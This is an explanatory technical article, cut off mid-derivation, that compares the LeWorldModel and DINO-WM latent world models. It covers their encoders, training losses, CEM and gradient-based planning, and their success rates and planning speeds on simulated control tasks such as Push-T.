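# LeWorldModel and DINO-WM compared: planning speed and success on control tasks

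## What was reported, and the ideas needed to follow it

LeWorldModel (LeWM) is a small neural network that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts in it. It can plan a simulated robot's actions in 0.98 seconds, while DINO-WM, an earlier model of the same general kind, takes 47 seconds. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) reported this 48-fold difference in *LeWorldModel* and found that the two models had broadly similar success on four simulated control tasks.

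DINO-WM takes 47 seconds to plan and LeWM takes 0.98 seconds, so LeWM is about 48 times faster (47 / 0.98 = 47.96). Anyone who writes that LeWM plans "47 times" faster has probably confused the seconds with the ratio, or divided by a planning time rounded up to one second. The mistake is easy to make from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues' project page for *LeWorldModel* (2026), which gives "~1 second", 47 seconds and the 48-fold speedup in a single sentence. The paper gives the speedup as "up to 48×" in its abstract and "~50×" under its chart of planning times.

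### The paper and its authors

The LeWM paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 13 March 2026 and was revised on 24 March, according to the Italian technology site Agenda Digitale. Press coverage spread in April and May, and much of it focused on the model's size. LeWM has 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. In *楊立昆對了？*, the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 compared that with language models that have tens of billions of parameters or more, and repeated the drop in planning time from 47 seconds to about one.

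Lucas Maes (the Montreal institute Mila and the Université de Montréal) and Quentin Le Lidec (New York University) contributed equally. Their co-authors are Damien Scieur (Mila and Samsung's SAIL laboratory), Yann LeCun (New York University) and Randall Balestriero (Brown University).

LeCun's name drew most of the attention and caused some confusion about whose work this is. He received the 2018 Turing Award and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. 鉅亨網 still gave that as his job in its article on LeWM, but he had announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta and had started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he would be its executive chairman, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* adds that he kept his professorship in New York. The Vietnamese site CafeF noted in *"Bố già" AI ra mắt mô hình AI mới* that AMI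 Labs closed a $1.03 billion funding round on 10 March, three days before the paper appeared.

Agenda Digitale went further and treated the paper as part of LeCun's industrial strategy. The paper's affiliations don't support that, since they list three universities and a Samsung laboratory but not AMI Labs, and nothing else in the paper makes LeWM an AMI Labs product. AMI Labs does work on the same idea. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun described the company's world models as built on the design that LeWM uses, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

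### From images to predictions

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts. The usual alternative is a policy, a network that goes straight from camera images to the next action. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *DINO-WM* that such a policy has to contain the solution to every task by the end of training, which in practice means that it must have been trained on similar tasks. A world model learns only what actions do. Once someone sets a goal, a search program chooses actions by trying out possible ones on the model and comparing the predicted results.

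Some world models predict the next video frame pixel by pixel, and researchers have used them as learned simulators of games such as Minecraft. Zhou and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, which is a serious drawback when a search needs thousands of predictions for one decision.

LeWM and DINO-WM therefore first compress each image into a latent, also called an embedding, and predict that. A latent is a smaller list of numbers that represents what the image contains. A frame in the LeWM experiments measures 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values, and LeWM reduces it to 192 numbers. DINO-WM keeps a far larger latent for each frame, which accounts for most of the difference in speed.

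Two networks do the work. The encoder turns an image into a latent. The predictor takes a latent and an action and produces the latent that should come next. In symbols, with $o_t$ for the image at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the latent:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a predicted latent, as opposed to one the encoder computed from a real image. In some tasks the predictor also receives the latents of a few earlier frames, because a single image doesn't show which way things are moving. To predict further ahead, the program feeds $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ back into the predictor with the next action to get $\hat{z}_{t+2}$, and so on. No new image enters this chain, so an early error carries over into every later step.

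This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and LeCun proposed it in 2022. A JEPA learns by predicting the latents of future or hidden input. It isn't trained to reconstruct the image, so it doesn't need to store details that don't affect what happens next. For example, it can leave out the grain of a tabletop when predicting where a block will slide.

LeWM trains on recorded episodes, each a series of frames with the actions that the agent took between them. The recordings need not show skilled behaviour, but they must cover the situations that the model will later have to predict. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between the predicted latent $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and the latent $z_{t+1}$ that the encoder computes from the actual next frame. Training could make this distance trivially small if the encoder turned every image into the same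 numbers, a failure known as collapse. LeWM prevents this with a second training term, SIGReg, which pushes the latents toward a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

### Planning toward a picture

Reinforcement learning, the common way to train an agent by trial and error, depends on a reward, which is a score for how well the agent is doing. Someone has to design the reward for each task, and a world model that learns to predict it is then tied to that task. LeWM and DINO-WM use no rewards, and the user instead specifies the goal with an image of the desired final scene, such as a block in the right place at the right angle.

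Planning then goes as follows. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents. A search program proposes a sequence of actions, and the predictor works out, step by step, the latent to which the sequence should lead. The program measures how far that final latent lies from the latent of the goal. For LeWM, Maes and colleagues write this cost as

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$$

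where $z_g$ is the latent of the goal image and $H$ is the number of predicted steps. A low cost means that the actions should bring the scene close to the picture. The program tries many sequences, keeps improving on the cheapest ones and hands the result to the agent. The networks themselves stay fixed throughout; only the actions change.

This approach lets one trained model be used for any number of goals within its environment, without retraining or a new score, if two conditions hold. First, a picture of the goal must exist. That is easy in these experiments, which take it from a later moment of a recorded episode, but harder for a robot that has to produce an arrangement nobody has photographed. Second, the latents must keep the differences that matter. If two scenes differ in the angle of a block but their latents are nearly the same, the search will accept the wrong angle because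 it scores almost as well as the right one. A planner with a poor latent can be fast and still miss the goal, so a planning time means little without the success rate.

### DINO-WM, PLDM and the four tasks

Zhou and colleagues, at New York University and Meta AI, introduced DINO-WM in November 2024, and the conference version by Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2025) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They used DINOv2, a vision model already trained on well over 100 million images, as a frozen encoder and trained only a predictor on top of it. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, and this one's training covered a broad range of images, but its latents are large and were not trained for planning.

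PLDM, by Vlad Sobal and colleagues, learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and has a compact latent, as LeWM does. To prevent collapse, it uses a training objective with seven terms and six adjustable weights, which make it laborious to tune. LeWM's objective has two terms and one weight that needs tuning. PLDM and LeWM plan at comparable speeds, so the 48-fold figure applies only to the comparison with DINO-WM. LeWM's advantage over PLDM must come from something other than planning speed.

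The three models are also not fully independent of each other. LeCun is an author of all three papers, and Balestriero is an author of the PLDM and LeWM papers. Maes and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. They also included three methods that learn a policy instead of searching with a world model. One imitates recorded actions, and the other two use reinforcement learning on recorded data.

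All four tasks are simulations in which the agent's actions vary continuously, like the turn of a steering wheel. In Push-T, a common robotics benchmark, the agent is a dot on a flat surface that must push a T-shaped block into a target position and cannot grip it. In Reacher, the agent must move a two-joint arm in a plane until its joints match a target configuration. In OGBench-Cube, the only three-dimensional task, a robot arm must pick up a cube and place it at a target location. In Two-Room, the simplest task, a dot must travel from one room to a point in the other through the only door in the wall.

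The choice of tasks is reasonable because it doesn't obviously favour LeWorldModel. For Push-T and Reacher, Maes and colleagues followed the set-up in the DINO-WM paper, and Two-Room comes from the team behind PLDM.

### Why planning time matters for a robot

A robot that plans with a world model carries out some or all of its plan, looks at the result and plans again, because the model's predictions are never exactly right. Each new plan takes the full planning time. In the LeWM experiments, one plan covers 25 simulator steps and an episode allows 50, so an agent may need two plans to reach its goal. Two plans take about a minute and a half at 47 seconds each, and about two seconds at 0.98 seconds each.

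A simulator can wait while the calculation runs, but the physical world keeps moving, so a plan based on a picture 47 seconds old may no longer fit the scene. *DDP-WM*, an ICML 2026 paper by other researchers, addresses the same problem. Its plain-language summary calls earlier world models "far too slow for real-time robotic control" and describes a method about nine times faster, which saves computation by concentrating on the parts of the scene that change.

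LeWM's planning time of 0.98 seconds may be short enough for a robot arm that sorts objects on a still table, but it is too long for a self-driving vehicle. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 13 metres in that time while still following its old plan. Agenda Digitale was therefore too generous when it wrote that, for both uses, cutting planning from 47 seconds to less than one makes the difference between unusable and usable. Maes and colleagues described the result more modestly as "narrowing the gap toward real-time control", and they tested LeWM only in simulation.

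Research on faster planning has also continued since March. In October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reported a successor design that plans 32.3 times faster than earlier JEPAs. In November, *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) reported an average success rate of 96.5% on the same four tasks, using a planner that refines its plans without step-by-step prediction.

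## One vector per frame against 196

DINO-WM represents each video frame with 196 vectors, while LeWM uses one. Both models begin with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and computes a vector of numbers for each. In every layer, attention recomputes each of these vectors, called tokens, as a weighted mixture of the others. After the last layer, DINO-WM keeps the vectors of all the patches, while LeWM keeps only a single summary vector.

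### A frame in DINO-WM

DINO-WM first shrinks each frame from 224 by 224 pixels to 196 by 196. Its frozen encoder, DINOv2, divides the frame into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The encoder produces 384 numbers for each patch, or 75,264 per frame.

The 196 vectors don't compress the shrunken image much, since it has 115,248 colour values. Their benefit is that they represent what is in the image and where. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) showed that patches containing the same part of an object get similar vectors in different pictures, even when the pose or style changes. Each vector also belongs to a known place in the image, so the grid preserves location.

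The predictor is a second transformer with 6 layers and 16 attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. Zhou and colleagues report about 19 million parameters for it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 million for a DINO-WM predictor with the same number of layers and heads. A small network turns the action into 10 numbers, which DINO-WM appends to every patch vector, increasing its length from 384 numbers to 394. The predictor then produces all 196 patches of the next frame at once.

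Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted patches and the patches that DINOv2 computes from the real next frame. With $h$ for the number of past frames that the predictor receives and $\phi$ for the small action network, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO-WM}} = \lVert \mathrm{pred}\big(z_{t-h+1:t},\, \phi(a_{t-h+1:t})\big) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here each $z$ is a full grid of 196 vectors. Because the encoder is frozen, the target $\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})$ stays fixed throughout training.

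### The same frame in LeWM

LeWM leaves the frame at 224 by 224 pixels. Its encoder is a ViT-Tiny, a small standard vision transformer with 12 layers and about 5 million parameters. The patches are again 14 pixels wide, so the encoder processes 256 of them in a 16 by 16 grid, more than DINO-WM's encoder does.

The encoder also has a class token (CLS), which belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them through attention. LeWM keeps only this token. A small projection layer converts it into the final latent of 192 numbers, about 390 times fewer than DINO-WM stores for the same frame. A vision transformer ends by rescaling each vector to a standard mean and spread. Maes and colleagues added the projection because they found that this rescaling kept SIGReg, the term that prevents collapse, from working properly.

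LeWM's predictor has 6 layers and 16 heads, like DINO-WM's, but about 10 million parameters. The action enters by a different route, adaptive layer normalisation. In each layer, the network standardises the numbers $x$ that represent the frame, then stretches and shifts them by amounts that depend on the action $a$. In its usual form the operation is

$$x \mapsto (1 + \gamma(a)) \odot \mathrm{norm}(x) + \beta(a)$$

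where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned functions and $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. Both functions start at zero, so the action has no effect at the beginning of training and gains influence gradually. This keeps the early phase of training stable.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeWM}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $Z$ is a batch of latents and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 0.1 by default. The prediction term looks like DINO-WM's, but here training also adjusts the encoder that produces the target $z_{t+1}$, so that the next latent becomes easier to predict. DINO-WM's encoder cannot adapt in this way. The two models' prediction errors are also not comparable with each other, because each loss measures distance in a different latent space.

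### Frame-skip, history and the token count

In these tasks, both models use a frame-skip of 5, taking every fifth frame and combining the five actions in between into one block. They skip frames because consecutive ones look almost alike, and a predictor could achieve a low error by nearly copying its input. A Push-T action has two numbers, so a block has ten, as *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), a later paper on safe control with such models, also reports. Each prediction covers five simulator steps, so a 25-step plan takes five predictions.

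DINO-WM succeeded more often on Push-T when its predictor had more recent frames from which to estimate motion. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 76% of episodes with one frame of history, 88% with two and 92% with three.

This improvement depended on a causal mask, which stops each frame from attending to later ones. A transformer processes a whole training sequence in one pass, so an unmasked predictor can use the frame it is supposed to predict, which it will not have during planning. Without the mask, success with three frames fell to 8%. LeWM also uses a causal mask, with a history of three frames on Push-T and OGBench-Cube and one on Two-Room. Zhou and colleagues also used one frame for their own task with two rooms and a door.

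With three frames of history, DINO-WM's predictor processes 3 × 196 = 588 tokens and LeWM's processes 3, a ratio that Maes and colleagues round to about 200. The gap is wider for attention, which relates tokens in pairs. Before masking, 588 tokens form 345,744 ordered pairs and 3 tokens form 9. The predictors' parameter counts differ only by a factor of about two.

### The case for patches

One way to make DINO-WM faster might be to keep DINOv2's class token and drop the patches. Zhou and colleagues tried this, along with two other frozen encoders that give one vector per image. Both are ResNet-18 networks, an older and smaller design than the vision transformer. One was trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, and the other, R3M, on videos of people handling objects. The table shows the planning success rate over 50 pairs of start and goal. Maze is a navigation task, and Wall is the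 task with two rooms.

| Frozen encoder | Vectors per frame | Maze | Wall | Reacher | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patches | 196 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2, class token | 1 | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M | 1 | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1 | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

The two DINOv2 rows matter most, because the same pretrained network produced both the patch vectors and the class token. On Push-T, planning succeeded in 45 of 50 episodes with the patches and in 22 with the class token. The single vectors did well only in Maze, where the agent has no object to manipulate. Patches also did better on two further tasks, one with a soft rope and one with a heap of particles. In these, the final arrangement was two to three times as far from the goal with the class token as with patches.

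Zhou and colleagues conclude that a single global vector loses the spatial detail that manipulation needs. DINOv2's training makes this plausible. One objective trains the class tokens of different crops of the same image to match. A vector that is the same for both crops cannot record exactly where in the frame an object sits. A separate objective trains the network to predict the vectors of hidden patches from their surroundings, which requires information about each location.

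### What a vector trained for the task can do

LeWM also plans from a class token. Its latent has 192 numbers, half as many as DINOv2's class token, yet it reached 96% on Push-T. The size of a single vector therefore cannot explain the poor result with DINOv2's class token. A better explanation is what DINOv2 had learned to encode in it. LeWM's encoder learns from recordings of the task itself, and its loss favours latents from which the next latent can be computed. In Push-T, these latents have to reflect the positions of the dot and the block, and the block's angle.

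The ResNet-18 results are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. DINO-WM's planner had a 20% success rate on Push-T when it used a ResNet-18 with frozen ImageNet weights. Maes and colleagues replaced LeWM's usual encoder with a ResNet-18, trained it together with the predictor, and got 94%. The two experiments also used different predictors and training set-ups, so we can't attribute the whole 74-point gap to training the encoder on the task. But the network's design clearly did not cause the frozen version's low success rate.

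Training on the task's own data is not enough by itself. PLDM also learns a compact latent from that data, but it reached 78% on Push-T in Maes and colleagues' tests. The training objective also affects how useful the vector is for planning. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (Fu and Ning, 2026) supports this. It added a term to LeWM's loss that compares pairs of actions with the changes they cause in the latent. If two actions point in opposite directions, the term pushes the changes they cause to do the same. Success rose by up to 20 percentage points over plain LeWM when the planner could try only 128 action sequences per round. The modified model still used one vector per frame, but the planner could find good actions more easily.

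Maes and colleagues also varied LeWM's design on Push-T. The ± figures show the spread between training runs.

| Version of LeWM | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|
| Default (ViT-Tiny encoder, small predictor, 10% dropout) | 96.0 ± 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 encoder | 94.0 ± 3.3% |
| Tiny predictor | 80.7 ± 6.5% |
| Base (larger) predictor | 86.7 ± 3.1% |
| No dropout in the predictor | 78.0 ± 6.5% |
| 50% dropout in the predictor | 66.7 ± 4.1% |
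| Extra loss for reconstructing the image | 86.0 ± 7.5% |

The choice of encoder hardly mattered, since the two-point difference is one episode in a test of 50 and well within the spread. The predictor's size mattered more, as both a smaller and a larger one did worse. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, and using 10% instead of none made an 18-point difference. Adapting LeWM to a new task may therefore require tuning more than the single weight in its loss.

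A training signal about the picture's appearance made planning worse in both LeWorldModel (last row of the table) and DINO-WM. When Zhou and colleagues also trained DINO-WM's predictor to reconstruct pixels, success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80%. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a signal leads the encoder to store visual details irrelevant to control.

Performance dropped when Maes and colleagues shortened the latent below about 184 numbers and barely improved above that, so the default of 192 can't be shortened much without hurting performance. This is surprising because five numbers describe the scene completely: two for the dot's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. Most of the 192 are evidently not needed to store the scene, but they may make the next latent easier to compute. The default worked on these tasks, but a more complicated scene may need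 a longer latent.

LeWM's results narrow Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a single vector per frame loses too much information for precise manipulation. This holds for a frozen, general-purpose encoder, but one vector can be enough when the encoder is trained on the task's own recordings. The evidence is good for Push-T and weaker for OGBench-Cube, where DINO-WM still did better.

### What training costs

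LeWM trains in a few hours on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics card named in the appendix to Maes and colleagues' paper. They used the same card for planning. Training makes 10 passes (epochs) over the recordings, in batches of 128 short clips. Each clip has four frames and four blocks of five actions.

Maes and colleagues trained every world model in their comparison for 10 epochs, so the 10 epochs are not an advantage over DINO-WM. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM for 100, but Maes and colleagues found that 10 were enough to match the published DINO-WM result on Push-T.

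The often-quoted size of 15 million parameters for LeWM is the sum of the encoder's 5 million and the predictor's 10 million, both rounded. Gao and Xu (2026) counted 18.0 million in *Fast LeWorldModel*, a paper about a faster variant. A reimplementation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *LeWorldModel (LeWM)*, also has about 18 million. The projection layers and the network that processes the actions probably account for much of the difference. This difference doesn't affect the comparison with DINO-WM, but 18 million is the better figure for estimating memory use.

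DINO-WM's training compute looks small only because it leaves out the encoder, which Meta had already trained. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion unlabelled web images and selected those that resembled images in several curated collections, which took up to two days on 160 GPUs. The final dataset, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. Maes and colleagues write "~124M", probably because they swapped two digits. Oquab and colleagues then trained a network of 1.1 billion parameters and used it to teach the smaller versions.

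They also describe this as two orders of magnitude more data than LeWM had. Counted in frames, it is about 150 times the size of the Two-Room recordings but only about 36 times the size of the Push-T recordings, which hold about 3.9 million frames. The difference in variety is greater, because every Push-T frame shows the same few objects on the same surface.

Zhou and colleagues used a pretrained encoder because they consider perception a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data. They argue that learning it from scratch in each new environment is inefficient and often impossible. LeWM shows that it is possible in four simulated environments, all with simple scenes and thousands of recorded episodes. The inefficiency argument is harder to dismiss, because Maes and colleagues trained a separate LeWM for each task. Every new domain therefore requires a new encoder, whereas DINO-WM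 can reuse DINOv2 unchanged.

Training LeWM takes a few hours on one GPU, which is modest but not always negligible. For its Push-T experiments, *Pixels to Proofs* fine-tuned an existing LeWM instead of training a new one, citing the size of the data set and the compute needed to train from scratch.

DINO-WM's encoder is already trained, but its predictor still needs many recordings to learn what actions do in a new environment. On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded 8% of the time with 200 recorded episodes, 48% with 1,000, 72% with 5,000 and 92% with 18,500. Maes and colleagues see pretraining on large collections of natural video as a way to reduce LeWM's own dependence on recordings from each domain, which would bring it closer to DINO-WM's use of a pretrained encoder.

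## How the planner searches for actions

LeWM and DINO-WM both choose actions with the cross-entropy method (CEM), a general search procedure that predates both models. CEM draws many random action sequences, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost and draws new ones near those. It needs only a cost for each sequence from the networks, so it works with either model.

### One plan, step by step

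On Push-T, a plan is a list of 50 numbers: five blocks of five actions, with two numbers per action. The encoder first turns the current image into $\hat{z}_0$ and the goal image into $z_g$. CEM then repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ plans $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(N)}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the first round, $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1 for every number in the plan.
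2. Roll out each plan with the predictor to the last of its $H$ blocks.
3. Compute each plan's cost, $J^{(i)} = \lVert \hat{z}^{(i)}_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$.
4. Keep the $K$ plans with the lowest cost, known as the elites, and fit the Gaussian to them:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} a^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \mathrm{Var}_{i \in \text{elites}}\big(a^{(i)}\big)$$

After the last round, the agent carries out $\mu$, the average of the final elites.

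Maes and colleagues used 300 samples, 30 elites and a horizon of 5 blocks, and they report 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks. One Push-T plan therefore takes 300 samples × 30 rounds × 5 blocks = 45,000 predictions. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) gives the same count for these settings. A plan with 10 rounds would take 15,000.

LeWM's released code uses a different number of search rounds from the LeWM paper on some tasks. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the released configuration runs 30 rounds on every task. That is also the default in the planning library's documentation, galilai-group's *Model-based planning solvers for action optimization*. On Reacher, Two-Room and OGBench-Cube, the released settings run three times as many rounds as the LeWM paper describes.

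DINO-WM uses the same squared distance, but computes it over the whole grid of patch vectors. Each predicted patch counts as close to the goal only if it resembles the patch at the same place in the goal image. LeWM computes the distance over 192 numbers, none of which belongs to a particular place in the image.

### A worked example

Suppose that a point starts at 0 and has to reach 3. A plan consists of two moves that add up, so its cost is $(3 - a_1 - a_2)^2$. The first round draws six plans:

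| Plan | End point | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (−1.2, 0.3) | −0.9 | 15.21 |
| (1.4, 0.9) | 2.3 | 0.49 |
| (0.1, −0.6) | −0.5 | 12.25 |
| (0.8, 1.9) | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| (−0.4, 1.1) | 0.7 | 5.29 |

CEM keeps two elites, (0.8, 1.9) and (1.4, 0.9). Their average is (1.1, 1.4), and their standard deviations are 0.3 for the first move and 0.5 for the second. CEM draws the next round of plans from a Gaussian with this mean and these standard deviations, which is narrower than the one it used in the first round. A random plan's chance of ending within 0.5 of the goal rises from about 3% in the first round to about 46% in the second.

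The average plan ends at 2.5 and has a cost of 0.25, which is worse than the best single sample's 0.09. CEM still uses the average because later rounds usually make up for the higher cost. The cost of the average plan also differs from the average cost of the elites, which is 0.29 here. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) warns about this difference in the LeWM planner, which reports the elites' average cost as its final score instead of the cost of the plan that the agent carries out.

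### Two plans per episode

In model predictive control (MPC), an agent plans, acts and then plans again. Maes and colleagues describe a version in which the agent executes only the first few actions before it replans, but in their experiments it carries out all five blocks, or 25 simulator steps. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes the same procedure for its LeWM planner.

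The 50-step limit allows the agent to make two 25-step plans. Each test starts from a randomly chosen moment in a recorded episode, and the goal image comes from about 25 steps later, so the first plan is just long enough to reach the goal. If the block slips on step 3, the agent still carries out the remaining 22 steps as planned and can correct for the slip only in the second plan.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much replanning helps DINO-WM. The table gives success rates, with plain gradient descent for comparison.

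| DINO-WM planner | Maze | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, no replanning | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| Gradient descent, no replanning | 22% | 28% | not reported |
| CEM with replanning (MPC) | 98% | 90% | 96% |

Replanning added 18 points on Maze and 22 on Wall but only 4 on Push-T, possibly because an agent can walk back from a wrong turn, while a block pushed to the wrong angle takes several careful pushes to correct.

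More frequent replanning may not help LeWM. In a two-scene test in *When More Planning Hurts*, CEM solved both scenes when it replanned every 25 steps and neither when it replanned every 5, even though it tried ten times as many plans with the shorter interval. The test also changed the number of past frames from one to three, so the result is only a hint. The planner scores each plan only by where it ends, 25 steps ahead, which could explain the failures. An agent that replans every 5 steps carries out only the start of each plan, so it may never reach the goal.

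### What the cost takes for granted

CEM ranks plans by latent distance alone, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out. This works if a smaller distance to the goal's latent means progress toward the goal. The training loss doesn't guarantee that, because it only trains the model to predict the next latent.

Liu and colleagues proved that the assumption can defeat a planner even when every prediction is exact and every search finds the best available plan. In their example, each state is a point $(s, s^2)$ on a curve and the goal is at $s = 2$, the point (2, 4). An action moves the agent forward along the curve by at most 1/8, and a plan has five actions, so one plan covers at most 5/8. The squared distance to the goal is

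$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

At $s = -1$ the distance is 9 + 9 = 18. The longest possible plan leads to $s = -0.375$, where the distance is about 20.5. Every plan that moves the agent ends farther from the goal than where it is now, so the best plan is to stay put, and the agent stays there forever. Nothing blocks the way to the goal, though, and farther along the distance falls to 10 at $s = 1$ and to zero at $s = 2$.

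A nearer target helps here, but better predictions can't, because the predictions are already perfect. When Liu and colleagues gave the same planner a series of intermediate points along the curve, it reached the goal in six plans.

A longer plan would also help in this example. With 25 actions, as in LeWM's experiments, the agent could move a distance of 3.125 from $s = -1$ and reach the goal within one plan. The proof is therefore more concerning for goals that one plan cannot reach than for the standard tests.

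### Where the search itself fails

CEM would have difficulties even with a perfect cost. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that it may settle on a local optimum, a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Using a single Gaussian makes this more likely. Suppose the dot in Push-T must get behind the block and can go round it on the left or the right. If half the elite plans go left and half go right, their average goes straight into the block. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but random variation among the early samples may decide which.

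They also note that CEM gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows. The toy example had two numbers, and a Push-T plan has 50. Even if a good plan needed only the right sign for each number, a random draw would get all 50 right about once in $10^{15}$ tries. CEM can still work because the elites only have to be better than the other samples, and each round builds on the last round's improvement. But a robot with many joints has more numbers per action, so 300 samples cover its possible plans more thinly. *Dream-MPC* (2026) calls planning by sampling highly inefficient or even intractable in high-dimensional spaces, and uses gradients instead.

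Errors in the world model cause the failure that is hardest to notice. CEM looks for plans with a low predicted cost, but a plan's predicted cost can be low either because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. In the toy example, suppose the model wrongly predicts that the plan (0.1, −0.6) ends at exactly 3. Its predicted cost drops from 12.25 to 0, and it becomes an elite alongside (0.8, 1.9). The new average is (0.45, 0.65), which actually ends at 1.1 instead of the 2.5 it would have reached without the error. One bad prediction in six undoes most of the round's progress. A search that tries 9,000 plans has many chances to find such an error.

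Liu and colleagues give the algebra behind this. If a plan really leads to the latent $e$ and the prediction is off by $r$, the cost is wrong by

$$2(e - z_g)^\top r + \lVert r \rVert^2$$

A modest prediction error can make a plan look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the error is toward the goal or away from it. The planner keeps the plans that look better, so it can choose poor plans even when the average prediction error is low.

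In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) weakened part of a trained LeWM's response to differences between actions by a quarter. On OGBench-Cube, the error over five predictions rose from 72.3 to 77.3, but success also rose, from 72% to 80%. The gain is four episodes in 50 and may be due to chance, but the larger prediction error clearly did not ruin the plans.

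CEM can also propose actions that the agent cannot take, because a Gaussian has no upper or lower limit. *When More Planning Hurts* reports an action with a value of 1.026, slightly outside the allowed range. If a simulator trims such an action, the agent takes a different action from the one the model scored. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their own planners by trimming every candidate before the model scores it.

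### Following the gradient instead

CEM ignores the fact that both networks are differentiable. A program can calculate how the cost would change if each action changed slightly, and then adjust all the actions in the direction that lowers it:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient gives a direction for all 50 numbers at once, whereas CEM estimates one from 300 random trials. Maes and colleagues compared CEM with three gradient methods on Push-T. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the update above. RMSProp rescales the step for each number according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam does the same and also averages the direction over recent steps.

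| Solver | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 96.0 ± 2.8% | 78.0 ± 5.0% |
| Adam | 84.0 ± 7.1% | 80.0 ± 3.3% |
| RMSProp | 67.3 ± 2.5% | 49.3 ± 8.3% |
| SGD | 26.0 ± 4.3% | 4.7 ± 0.1% |

CEM was clearly the best choice for LeWM. The large gap between SGD and Adam suggests that the gradients are useful but badly scaled. If the planning objective is much more sensitive to some actions than to others, a single step size will be too large for the first group or too small for the second. Adam partly corrects for this.

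Much of LeWM's advantage over PLDM on Push-T appears only when planning with CEM. LeWM leads by 18 points with CEM but by only 4 with Adam, which is within the spread between runs. PLDM did about equally well with both planners, so the lead shrinks mainly because LeWM does worse with Adam.

DINO-WM's 28% with gradient descent and LeWM's 26% with SGD come from different papers with different set-ups, so the similar figures don't show that the two models are equally hard to plan with by gradients. Zhou and colleagues suggested that extra terms in the training loss or the planning cost might improve gradient planning, but left this for later work.

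In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried to improve gradient planning by changing how the world model is trained. A world model learns to predict the results of recorded actions, but a planner may use it to evaluate actions unlike any in the recordings. They generated additional training data to close this gap. Gradient planning then matched or outperformed CEM on a variety of manipulation and navigation tasks, in 10% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that the weakness of gradient planning can be overcome, but it depends on training the world model differently.

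### Straighter paths through the latent space

Changing the shape of the latent space can also help the planner. As an agent moves steadily toward a goal, its latent traces a path. If that path bends a lot, as in the example with the curve $(s, s^2)$, the straight-line distance between two latents is a poor measure of how many steps lie between them.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, added a penalty for bends. They take two consecutive changes in the latent, $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ and $v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$, and add

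$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \cos(v_t, v_{t+1})$$

to the training loss. The term is zero when the two changes point the same way. In a maze, the distances between DINOv2's latents did not match the number of steps that the agent needed to get from place to place. After straightening, they matched closely.

Wang and colleagues also proved that straightening makes the cost easier for gradient descent, in a simplified setting where the latent follows a linear rule, $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$. The speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number $\kappa$, which compares how sharply the cost curves in its steepest direction and in its shallowest one. A large value means slow progress. If the matrix $A$ differs from the identity by at most $\varepsilon$, which must be less than 1, then for a plan of $H$ steps

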